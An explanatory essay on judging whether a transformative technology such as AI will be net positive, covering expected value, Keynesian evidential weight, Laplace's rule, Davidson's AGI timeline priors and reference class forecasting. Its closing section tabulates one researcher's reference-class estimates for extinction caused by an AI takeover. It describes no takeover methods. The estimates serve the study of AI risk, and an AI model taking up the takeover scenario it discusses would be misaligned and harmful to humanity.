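# Can Anyone Be Confident That a Transformative Technology Will Be Net Positive? Priors and Evidence for Unprecedented Events

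## What it means to say a technology will be net positive

A transformative technology changes how a whole society lives and produces, on the scale of agriculture or industrial power. People call such a technology *net positive* if they think it will leave the world better off, on balance, than it would be without it. Much of the recent argument over whether a technology will be net positive concerns advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but the same question arises for nuclear power, gene editing and other potentially transformative technologies.

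Some people are very confident that a transformative technology will be net positive or net negative, but it is not obvious what justifies their confidence. A doctor who calls a new drug beneficial can cite trials comparing patients who took it with patients who did not, but nobody can run such a trial on a civilisation. People must rely instead on a few earlier upheavals that may or may not resemble the new one, theories about how the technology will behave, and the judgment of those who have studied it. Whether this evidence can support a firm view should be settled before anyone uses that view to argue for speeding a technology up or stopping it.

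### What the claim leaves out

The claim that a technology will be net positive is incomplete unless the speaker specifies what the comparison is with, whose lives count, over how long, and by which values. Two people who specify these differently can wrongly think they disagree about the technology.

To call a technology net positive is to compare the world with it to the world without it, not to the world before it. A country whose living standards fall after it adopts a new energy source may still have gained, if they would have fallen further otherwise. The comparison also depends on the alternative, which could be that the technology never arrives, arrives twenty years later, or arrives first in a rival country. When the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", he is comparing AI sooner with AI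 later. Someone could agree that AI is better than no AI and still reject that claim because they think a slower arrival would be safer.

Whether a technology is net positive can depend on whose lives count. In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher (2022) points out that an optimist may be speaking for one person, a society, all of humanity or everything that exists, and may give a different answer at each scale. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *Nobody Knows Anything*, quotes a thought experiment from Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JP Morgan, about a button that replaces all of the roughly 2 million commercial truckers in the United States. Pressing it would save fuel, time and lives, but the drivers, who in Dimon's telling earn $120,000 a year on average, would find that their next job is stocking shelves for $25,000.

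On those figures, the drivers would together lose about $190 billion a year, and the firms that paid them would save $240 billion. Leaving aside the cost of the machines, society would be about $50 billion a year better off, even without counting lives saved on the roads. Dimon still thinks society should not agree to it. His objection is compatible with these sums, because it rests on a view about whether gains to some people can make up for losses of that size to others. Someone who calls a technology "net positive" without further explanation leaves their own view on that question unclear.

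The period matters because a technology's effects can switch between good and bad over time, and because they are harder to predict further ahead. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel (2018) asks what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialisation go well in a way that would last until today, and finds it hard to name anything. Garfinkel is discussing influence, but a similar problem applies to forecasting. Someone in 1780 could have been sure that steam power would change England enormously without having a good way to tell whether the change would look welcome in 2018. The period also affects what counts as a harm. Garfinkel notes that even a mid-sized war may have little lasting effect for someone concerned only with the very long run, a view Garfinkel calls somewhat callous.

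The remaining disagreement is about values. One person sees more income and a wider choice of goods as gains, while another thinks a simple life is better. Longer lives might bring boredom, or divide society by who can afford them. Danaher describes a common way around such disputes, "pluralistic overwhelm", in which someone lists many values and argues that things improve on all of them, so nobody has to choose. This works well when every indicator improves, but it doesn't help with a technology that might cure most diseases and might also cause a catastrophe, because the values conflict and someone has to weigh them against each other. In *VET*, the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) goes further and doubts that communities with different value systems could ever all regard a single AI system as positive.

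### Good prevailing, or things getting better

Danaher asks what a person would have to show to be a reasonable optimist about technology. He defines optimism as the stance that the good does or will prevail over the bad, and techno-optimism adds that technology plays a key role in bringing this about. In his account, an argument for techno-optimism has four premises, the first three of which he takes from the philosopher Margaret Boden's 1960s work on optimism.

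1. Facts: the relevant facts, present or future, are probably such and such.
2. Values: these are the criteria for judging whether good prevails.
3. Evaluation: judged by those criteria, the facts probably add up to more good than bad.
4. Technology: technology probably plays a key role in making that so.

A pessimist can use the same template to reach the opposite conclusion, and has just as much to prove. Each premise can fail separately. The psychologist Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, which Danaher treats as the model case for optimism about the present, supplies many facts and values, covering life expectancy, child mortality, poverty and much else over 250 to 300 years. Its support for the technology premise is less straightforward, because Pinker gives the deeper credit to reason, science and humanism. Arguments about the future are also harder to support because their facts are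 predictions.

Danaher also distinguishes strong from weak techno-optimism. The strong form holds that good will certainly prevail by a wide margin, and that technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. The weak form holds only that good may prevail by a small margin, and that technology is important but not decisive. Danaher finds the strong form indefensible and argues for a modest form that depends on people building the right institutions.

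The philosopher Peter Königs accepts much of this framework but thinks the definition is wrong. He argues that someone who firmly believes technology will make the world much better is an optimist, whether or not they think the world contains more good than bad overall. The definition fits single technologies even less well, since a person can be hopeful about gene editing without thinking it will make good outweigh bad in the world. Königs thinks the reason to care about optimism is practical, because to decide whether to welcome a technology or hold it back, we need to know whether we can expect it to improve matters.

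Danaher anticipated a definition like this, based on improvement, and raised two objections. First, if the world is wretched and everyone gets one extra ice cream a week, the world has improved, but nobody would call that grounds for optimism. Second, whether things are "better" depends on which alternative world they are compared with, and there are always many. The second objection is serious, but it seems to be a reason to name the alternative rather than give up the comparison. Danaher is also mainly interested in technology as a whole, and a world without any technology is hard even to imagine. For a single technology that a society could still delay or refuse, improvement is the more useful notion, and it fits the ordinary meaning of "net positive". The four premises then need only small changes. The facts must cover two worlds, one with the technology and one without, and the technology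 premise becomes the claim that the technology causes the difference between them.

Königs points out that people rarely know what a technology will do and can at best attach rough probabilities to a range of outcomes. On this account, an optimist is someone who thinks that, given the possible outcomes and their probabilities, we should prefer the technology's arrival to the status quo. Someone who believes a technology has an 80% chance of doing good and a 20% chance of wiping out humanity is a pessimist about it, even though they think it will probably turn out well.

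### Probably good and good in expectation

The usual way to judge a spread of outcomes is by its *expected value*, which is the sum of the outcomes' values, each weighted by the outcome's probability. Here, zero represents the world without the technology, and the speaker's values determine the units.

A technology with a 90% chance of an outcome worth +10 and a 10% chance of one worth −200 will probably be good. But its expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = 9 − 20 = −11, so by this measure the world is better off without it. A technology with a 40% chance of +100 and a 60% chance of −10 will probably be a disappointment, yet its expected value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (−10) = 40 − 6 = +34.

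"It will probably be fine" and "we should want it" are different claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other. In the first example, even if we are 95% sure of the good outcome, the expected value is still slightly negative (9.5 − 10 = −0.5). It turns positive only when the chance of the bad outcome drops below about 4.8%. An optimist who shows only that harm is unlikely, or a pessimist who shows only that it would be enormous, hasn't established whether the technology will be net positive, because that depends on both the probability and the size of the harm.

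Seeing the outcome does not settle the question either. The first technology turns out well nine times in ten, and its opponents then look foolish, even though they were right to oppose it on these numbers.

Expected value also has limits, because it requires placing all outcomes on one scale, and people disagree about where human extinction belongs on any scale. Königs asks how small the risk of extinction would have to be before we should welcome a superintelligent AI, and leaves the question open.

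### Credence and the weight of evidence

The probabilities in those calculations were simply given. For a real technology, somebody has to supply them, and each one is a *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. A credence of 0.9 that a technology will be net positive means treating that claim as nine times as likely to be true as false.

Car insurance shows where such numbers come from when there are good records of past cases. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), also uses this example. Suppose 5 in every 100 drivers in a city have an accident each year. That frequency is the *base rate*, and the city's drivers are the *reference class*, the set of past cases that supplies it. An insurer who knows only a new customer's address can start with a *prior* of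 0.05, the credence held before any specific evidence comes in. After learning that the customer is nineteen and drives a sports car, the insurer might raise it to 0.09. If about 9 in 100 customers rated at 0.09 have an accident, the insurer is well *calibrated*, which means the stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

It takes many forecasts to check whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If someone assigns a probability of 0.9 to an event and it doesn't happen, they may have judged badly, or the estimate may have been sound and the one-in-ten outcome occurred. When the forecast is about a technology that arrives only once, we can't tell which from that forecast alone.

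A credence also leaves out how much evidence it is based on. In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) illustrated this with two urns. One contains equal numbers of black and white balls. The other contains them in unknown proportion, with no reason to expect more of either colour. The probability of drawing a white ball is ½ for both urns, but more is known about the first. Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a probability its *weight*. Relevant new evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability. Keynes described weight metaphorically as the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and probability as the difference between them.

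Both credences are ½, but they respond differently to new evidence. Suppose you draw ten balls, putting each one back, and all ten are white. For the urn with equal numbers, the probability that the next ball is white is still ½. For the other urn, if it is large and every proportion seemed equally likely at the start, the probability rises to about 11/12, so only that credence was fragile.

High credences can be fragile in the same way. An engineer may be 90% sure that a bridge will last fifty years because hundreds like it have, and news of one collapse would hardly change that estimate. Someone who is 90% sure that a new technology will benefit humanity because of a single persuasive argument may lose that confidence if a friend finds a flaw in the argument.

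Keynes held that a high-weight argument is not "more likely to be right" than a low-weight one with the same probability. He also thought we often cannot tell which of two arguments has more weight, unless they share a conclusion and one includes all the other's evidence and more. He found it plausible that weight should matter for decisions, and that people who know little should often learn more before acting, but he saw no clear rule for when to stop looking. He doubted that the theory had much practical significance. It seems more significant than he thought for technologies without precedent, where the evidence is thin and a decision may be hard to undo.

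Keynes later returned to this distinction in the *General Theory*. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (Runde, 1990) recounts that he warned against relying on matters that are "very uncertain" and explained in a footnote that this does not mean "very improbable". Everyday talk about confidence blurs the same distinction. "I'm not confident that this technology will be good" can mean that the speaker puts the chance near one half, or that the speaker has a number in mind, perhaps a high one, but would not be surprised to abandon it next month. In the second case, some philosophers would replace the single number with a range, a proposal called imprecise credence.

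### Three positions

Andreessen's manifesto is a clear recent example of confident optimism. The manifesto claims that everything good is "downstream of growth", that technology is the only perpetual source of growth, and that more technology can solve any material problem, natural or man-made. Andreessen applies this to AI without reservation and counts the precautionary principle, which favours restraint where harm is uncertain, among the enemies of progress.

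Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, are confident pessimists. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, every human will die. On the book's website (under "So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?"), they say they are not completely certain, but they call death "overwhelmingly more likely". They think governments can still prevent superintelligence from being built.

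Both camps expect AI to become extremely powerful, so Morris sorts them by whether they expect the effects to be good or bad. People who deliberately keep their confidence low doubt that anyone can know which it will be, or attach a useful number to it. Thompson, after many conversations with AI executives, investors and economists, concludes that "nobody knows anything" about where AI will take the economy in the next few years. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more narrowly, and in more detail, that published probabilities of human extinction from AI have neither a suitable reference class nor an adequate theory behind them, and that governments should not base policy on such guesses.

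## Formal rules for probabilities without a track record

Someone with no suitable reference class and no adequate theory might still hope to get a starting probability from mathematics alone. The oldest rule for this, the *principle of indifference*, gives all outcomes the same probability if there is no reason to expect one more than another. If a prize is behind one of three closed doors, each door gets a probability of 1/3, and few people would object.

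With a new technology, it is hard to decide which outcomes should count as the doors. Suppose we have no idea how it will turn out. If the possible outcomes are "good" and "bad", the principle gives a good outcome a probability of 1/2. If we use a five-step scale instead (very good, good, neutral, bad, very bad), each step gets 1/5, and the chance of a good or very good outcome drops to 2/5. If we then split "very bad" into "very bad but recoverable" and "human extinction", each of the six outcomes gets 1/6, so the chance of a good or very good one falls to 1/3 and extinction has a probability of 1/6. These probabilities changed even though we learned nothing about the technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) quotes Terrence Fine's argument that someone who is truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is just as ignorant about their combinations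 and subdivisions, yet the principle assigns different probabilities depending on which of these we use.

A more careful choice of scale doesn't fix this. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagines a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long. The chance that a cube's side is at most half a foot depends on which measurement we assume is equally likely to take any value in its range. If it is side length, the chance is 1/2. If it is face area, the chance is 1/4, because a half-foot side gives a face of 1/4 of a square foot. If it is volume, the chance is 1/8.

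The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to rescue the principle of indifference by requiring that equivalent versions of a problem get the same probabilities. Sometimes only one assignment passes this test, but applying the test requires knowing which versions are equivalent, and for a new technology that is usually part of the dispute. Physicists face a similar choice when they count the ways particles can occupy states. One way of counting works for photons and another for electrons, and nobody could have known which worked for which without experiments.

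The choice of scale can change a decision. Suppose we know only that a technology's chance of causing a catastrophe lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. If we treat every percentage in that range as equally likely, the average is about 5%. If we treat every order of magnitude as equally likely, it is about 2.1%. If we write the risk as "1 in N" and treat every N from 10 to 1,000 as equally likely, it is about 0.5%. In the earlier example with outcomes worth +10 and −200, the technology was worth having only if the chance of the bad outcome was below about 4.8%. We would narrowly reject it using the first method and accept it using the other two.

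Defenders reply that the principle only describes how to handle ignorance, since unequal probabilities would imply some knowledge. Critics answer that a completely ignorant person should give a range of probabilities, or none.

### Learning from a run of cases

The principle of indifference also provides no way to update probabilities from experience, so the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace added a *rule of succession*. Suppose every invention has the same unknown chance p of causing a catastrophe and, before looking at the record, we consider every value of p between 0 and 1 equally plausible (a uniform prior).

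Now suppose that s of the first n inventions caused catastrophes. For any given p, the probability of such a record is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Because the prior is flat, Bayes' theorem gives our updated belief about p the same shape. The chance that the next invention causes a catastrophe is the average of p under this updated belief:

∫ pˢ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp ÷ ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. For whole numbers a and b, ∫ pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ dp = a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, so the expression becomes

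[(s + 1)! (n − s)! / (n + 2)!] ÷ [s! (n − s)! / (n + 1)!] = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

This is the fraction of catastrophes we would get by adding two imaginary cases to the record, one with a catastrophe and one without. The same rule gave 11/12 for Keynes's second urn, after ten white balls in ten draws.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys used a prior with more weight near 0 and 1, which suits the idea that many things either almost always happen or almost never do. Using it amounts to adding half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure to the record, so after s successes in n trials, the estimated probability of success on the next trial is (s + ½)/(n + 1).

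Medical researchers often ask instead how high the risk could be without making a clean record surprising. If the risk is p, the chance of n cases in a row without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for trials of more than 30 patients in which none suffered a particular harm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that the absence of a harm in a trial doesn't show that the drug cannot cause it.

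Here is what the three rules give if no invention so far has caused a catastrophe:

| Inventions without a catastrophe | Laplace, next invention | Jeffreys, next invention | Rule of three, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 30% (rough) |
| 100 | 0.98% | 0.50% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.3% |

The Laplace and Jeffreys estimates differ by about a factor of two, which matters much less than the length of the record. Even the low probability in the last row applies only to a single invention. Under Laplace's rule, after 1,000 inventions without a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 will cause a catastrophe is about 50%.

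### What counts as a trial

The results depend mostly on n, the number of past cases, which depends on what someone chooses to count. If every patented device is a trial, n is in the millions and the risk looks negligible. If only agriculture and industrial power count, n is 2, and Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance of catastrophe for the next technology of that kind. The formula doesn't specify which cases to count, and it doesn't adjust the clean record for the fact that a bad enough catastrophe would have left nobody to record it.

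The derivation also assumed that every invention has the same chance of causing a catastrophe. Zabell (1989) traces the debate over the rule up to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who replaced this assumption with a weaker one called exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable for us if we would give a record of them the same probability whatever order its outcomes came in. This assumption is reasonable for draws from an urn, but much less so for a list of inventions that ends with an engineered virus or a superintelligent machine, since people single these out because they seem unlike the rest.

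Laplace knew that his rule uses only the count of past outcomes. He used it to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, and added that the chance is far greater for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons. But someone who understands a new way for a technology to go wrong should worry more than the count alone would justify.

Anyone using such rules must also choose how much weight to give the record. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a family of rules which, when there are two possible outcomes, give an outcome seen s times in n trials a probability of (s + λ/2)/(n + λ). Setting λ to 2 gives Laplace's rule, and setting it to 1 gives Jeffreys's. A larger λ gives the record less weight. With λ = 20, the risk after a hundred inventions without a catastrophe is 8.3%, the same as Laplace's rule gives after ten. Carnap hoped to find a logic of evidence, but,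 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, any particular value of λ seems arbitrary.

Laplace's uniform prior also gives zero probability to the claim that no invention in an endless series will ever cause a catastrophe, however long the clean record is. In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a rule that avoids this. It puts half of the prior on the risk being exactly zero and spreads the other half evenly over all other values. After n inventions without a catastrophe, the chance that the next one causes one is then 1/(n + 2)². For a hundred inventions, that is about 0.01%, roughly a hundred times lower than Laplace's 0.98%. Both estimates use the same evidence, so the difference comes entirely from the 50% probability that Haldane's rule gives at the start to inventions being unable to cause a catastrophe.

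### A worked example: when will AI arrive?

Forecasters have used a modified version of Laplace's rule to estimate when a transformative technology will arrive. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who by 2021 had learned only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet. He asks what that person should have believed about when AGI would arrive.

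The plain version of Laplace's rule treats each year of AGI research as a trial. With 64 failures by the end of 2020, the chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is 65/81, or about 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Those early figures also depend on the length of each trial. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction for applying the rule to events over time. More broadly, as *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains, assuming a 50% chance at the first step typically makes unprecedented events look too likely.

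Davidson therefore leaves four things open: when the trials start, what counts as a trial, how likely the first trial is to succeed, and how quickly failures should lower the chance of success on later trials. In his preferred version, if the first trial has a 1 in N chance of success, the next trial after n failures has a 1 in (N + n) chance.

To choose N, Davidson looks at four reference classes, including ambitious goals that scientific fields have set themselves and famous mathematical conjectures. One estimate uses the history of technologies that transformed work and society. Assuming that there have been two such technologies, it implies a first-year chance below 1 in 130. Researchers solve a given conjecture at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. Davidson calls these arguments "fairly weak" and settles on 1 in 300, with 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 as a reasonable range. With N at 300 and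 64 failures, the chance for 2021 is 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%.

He then changes what counts as a trial. If a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, the estimate rises to 8%, because the field was growing quickly. If it is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system, the estimate is 15%. Davidson gives each definition an initial weight of 30% and puts the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight away from the versions that gave AGI the highest probability of arriving before 2021. The resulting probability of AGI is 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky adds the figure of about 13% for 2060 and applies these results to transformative AI. He uses them to argue that its arrival this century shouldn't seem too far-fetched to consider,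 and his own probabilities are higher.

The choice of N matters most. With calendar years as trials, the estimate for 2036 is 12% if N is 50 but only 0.5% if N is 3,000. A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method, objects that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and so cannot have a sensible probability. Davidson answers this kind of worry by saying that the trials need not be real, because the method is just a way of spreading belief over how much effort AGI will take. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but choosing N still requires judgment.

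Events since 2021 affect the forecast in both directions. Davidson calculated that if nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025, the chance of it by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. Higher spending raises the estimate. In one of his calculations, it rises from 7% to 13% if the largest training run in 2036 costs $100 billion instead of $100 million. His central case has the largest run costing $1 billion by 2036, whereas *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in developing and deploying AI models.

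The calculation leaves out the most important new evidence, which is that AI systems have become vastly more capable since 2021. The method counts only whether AGI exists, so a year of rapid progress is one more failure, just as a year of stagnation would be. Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about how close AGI is because he wanted a starting point that others could adjust using that evidence. Someone forecasting AGI now should rely mainly on that evidence, and the 8% is mostly of historical interest.

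Davidson came to distrust priors that appeal to simplicity or symmetry, and he recommends basing priors on several reference classes instead. This is harder to do for a technology's value than for its arrival. Whether AGI exists is roughly a yes-or-no question, but whether a past technology was net positive depends on the comparison, population, period and values we choose.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

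All of these rules need a list of possible outcomes, and for a new technology the list is probably incomplete. A natural remedy is to add "something else" as an outcome. Philosophers call this the *catch-all hypothesis*, but it is hard to reason about.

A committee assessing a plan to release genetically altered mosquitoes might give 90% to the plan working as intended, 8% to harms it has listed, and 2% to something else. If a field trial then finds that bats in the area have changed their diet, the committee needs to know how likely that finding would be under each hypothesis to update its probabilities. It can estimate this for the listed hypotheses, but nobody can say how likely the finding is given "something else". The committee can still revise the probabilities of the listed outcomes relative to one another, but it has no principled way to revise the 2%. If it had given unlisted outcomes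 a probability of zero, no evidence could have raised that probability under Bayes' theorem.

With enough data, we can estimate how often something new will turn up. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a method for this that grew out of their wartime codebreaking. Suppose an industry has recorded 200 accidents, and 14 of them had causes that appear only once in the record. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next accident will have a new cause is 14/200, or 7%. This is the share of recorded accidents whose cause would be new if we compared each one with the other 199.

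This method works well for common events such as accidents in a mature industry. For a technology that hasn't arrived, there are no accidents to count, so the estimate is 0/0, which is undefined. After the first accident it is 1/1, which implies only that the next accident is certain to be of a new kind. The method also doesn't estimate how bad a new kind of accident would be, which is what matters most for a catastrophe.

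Carpenter and colleagues suggest shrinking the catch-all by imagining what it might contain. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined. When a new drug might harm the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and only have to estimate how often the drug causes it. With advanced AI, many possible harms may be ones nobody has imagined. Relying on the record alone can also lead people to what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the assumption that nothing worse can happen than the worst thing that already has.

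Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal on an exercise that the US government sets for insurers. In one version, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, and the insurers have to estimate their losses. No such attack has happened. Carpenter and colleagues want an agency to write equally detailed stories about AI catastrophes, and a separate group of underwriters to estimate each story's probability and cost. The agency would combine and publish the estimates, then write another story. In their mathematical model, repeating this process gives better estimates of risk than past events alone, under certain assumptions, including that nobody forgets a scenario once someone has imagined it. The process can also calm people, because a vague fear may look much less plausible once someone spells out each step.

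The exercise would probably uncover risks that a short list misses, but the probabilities would be harder to trust than the stories. An insurer pricing the Atlanta bomb can draw on what is known about explosives, buildings and past claims, but one pricing a catastrophe caused by a kind of machine that doesn't exist yet has much less to go on, much like Davidson when choosing N.

The proposal also covers only harms, but a technology may have benefits that nobody has imagined. Assessors who search hard only for unlisted harms will lean towards pessimism. An optimist who lists a hundred uses and leaves the dangers as "something else" has the opposite bias. Without further evidence, we don't know whether the missing harms and benefits would make the technology look better or worse overall.

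### Why the starting point matters so much for a one-off event

People who use Bayesian methods often play down the choice of prior, because enough data will "wash it out". Suppose one person starts with a 1/2 chance that an invention will cause a catastrophe, and another starts with 1/1,000. Both update as in Davidson's preferred version. After 100 inventions without a catastrophe, their estimates are 1/102 and 1/1,100, so the first is still more than ten times the second. After 100,000 cases, which is as much data as car insurers have, the estimates are 1/100,002 and 1/101,000, and the choice of prior hardly matters.

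For a technology that arrives once and resembles nothing before it, the two people still hold their initial probabilities of 1/2 and 1/1,000 when society has to decide. If society goes ahead and nothing goes wrong, they move to 1/3 and 1/1,001. They still disagree almost as much as before, and the evidence came too late to inform the decision.

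## Choosing which past cases to compare with

Davidson recommends taking priors from several sets of past cases, but someone still has to choose the sets. An aircraft about to take off can be compared with all aircraft, with aircraft of the same model, or with aircraft its airline has flown in the last ten years. Each set has a different crash rate, and it isn't obvious which one to use as the chance that this aircraft will crash. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

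In 1876 the English logician John Venn illustrated the reference class problem with John Smith, an Englishman of fifty with tuberculosis, and asked how likely he was to live to sixty-one. The death rates for Englishmen of fifty and for people with tuberculosis give different answers, and each of Smith's countless other properties would put him in another class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, suggested using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This doesn't always pick out a single class, because there may be good records for Englishmen of fifty and for people with tuberculosis, but too few for Englishmen of fifty with tuberculosis.

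People also disagree about what kind of thing a new technology is. Advanced AI is an invention, a commercial product, a possible cause of human extinction and perhaps a new kind of intelligent agent. Past inventions, products, threats and intelligent species have very different records.

### A problem for every kind of probability

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues that the main definitions of probability all have their own versions of the problem, not only frequentism, which defines a probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. The classical definition relies on the principle of indifference, so the answer depends on how someone divides up the outcomes. Logical probabilities like Carnap's depend on which evidence someone includes and how they describe it. Philosophers who think of probability as a physical tendency,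 such as a coin's tendency to land heads half the time, have to specify which features of the coin and the toss matter.

People who treat probabilities as degrees of belief can avoid choosing a reference class if they require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. But a consistent person can then give a catastrophe almost any probability, and nobody else has a reason to act on it. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory theories". A stricter account, on which beliefs should match known frequencies, has to specify which frequencies. Devanesan (2023) similarly argues in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that calling a patient's risk a degree of belief doesn't help a doctor decide which objective considerations should determine it.

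Hájek proposes treating all probabilities as conditional. An aircraft has one probability of crashing given its model and another given its airline, and neither is the true one. He concedes that this doesn't tell a passenger which to use. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer can test which ways of grouping drivers best predict accidents, but nobody can run that test on a technology that arrives once.

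### The outside view

Psychologists became interested in reference classes because plans often go wrong. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They called forecasting from the details of a plan the *inside view*, and setting those details aside to look at how similar cases turned out the *outside view*.

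In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells Kahneman's favourite example. Kahneman had joined a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel, and its members estimated they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. He realised that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

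Experiments show the same pattern. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* describes several by the psychologist Roger Buehler and colleagues. People who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and actually finished one day before. The researchers also asked the students when they had finished similar work in the past, and their answer, one day before the deadline, matched the actual result.

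Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, found errors of this kind on a much larger scale. After adjusting for inflation, costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. Railways also carried an average of 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast. Cost forecasts were too low on average, and their accuracy hadn't improved in 70 years. Bad data doesn't explain this pattern well, because it should cause errors in both directions that shrink as methods improve. Flyvbjerg blames both honest optimism and deliberate understatement by people who want their projects approved.

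In his remedy, *reference class forecasting*, the forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. For British roads, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used 172 completed projects. If a planner estimates that a motorway will cost £100 million, the government would need to budget £115 million for an even chance of not overspending, or £132 million for an 80% chance. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* lists the UK, the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among the places that have used the method.

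Reference class forecasting was first used in practice in 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected the line to cost about £320 million, including an allowance for overruns. Reviewers using the new method estimated that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80% chance. They warned that even these figures were probably low. The line that the city finally opened in 2014, on a somewhat different route, cost about £628 million in 2004 prices. The reviewers' estimates were closer than the promoters', but still far too low.

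These studies are strong evidence that planners' own forecasts are biased, but weaker evidence that reference class forecasts are accurate, because none of the several hundred forecasts Flyvbjerg reviewed used a reference class. The cases also suited the method, partly because many projects had been completed and accountants could measure the outcome within a few years.

Flyvbjerg thinks the outside view helps most with projects that are new to the people planning them but use familiar technology, such as a city's first tram when other cities have built hundreds. He accepts that the method may miss outcomes with no historical precedent, and that a suitable class of past projects is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls choosing the class "both art and science", and says the hardest part is finding good past projects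 with valid data.

### Reference classes for human extinction

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried the method on a technology with no close precedent, AI more capable than humans at virtually everything. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes for the chance that such AI would cause human extinction. He calls the work rough and recommends using its results only as a starting point.

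The table shows his main results for the first fifty years after such AI arrives. He weighted the estimates within each class by how plausible and distinct he found them.

| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species they drive to extinction | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of extinction, given that none has caused it so far | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
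| Consumer products | Share with a serious or fatal defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.06% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.104% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

The comparison with species comes from a common argument that AI could leave humans in the position of gorillas, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Freitas-Groff gives this class the most weight. He also includes invasive mammals, which bring new abilities to an ecosystem even if they aren't especially clever.

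He gives the next most weight to known extinction threats, such as asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and engineered diseases. The highest figure is for biological terrorism. He suspects that this class underestimates the risk from AI, because an accident is unlikely to kill everyone but something pursuing a goal might. The class could also overestimate the risk, because researchers have at least shown how these threats could kill everyone.

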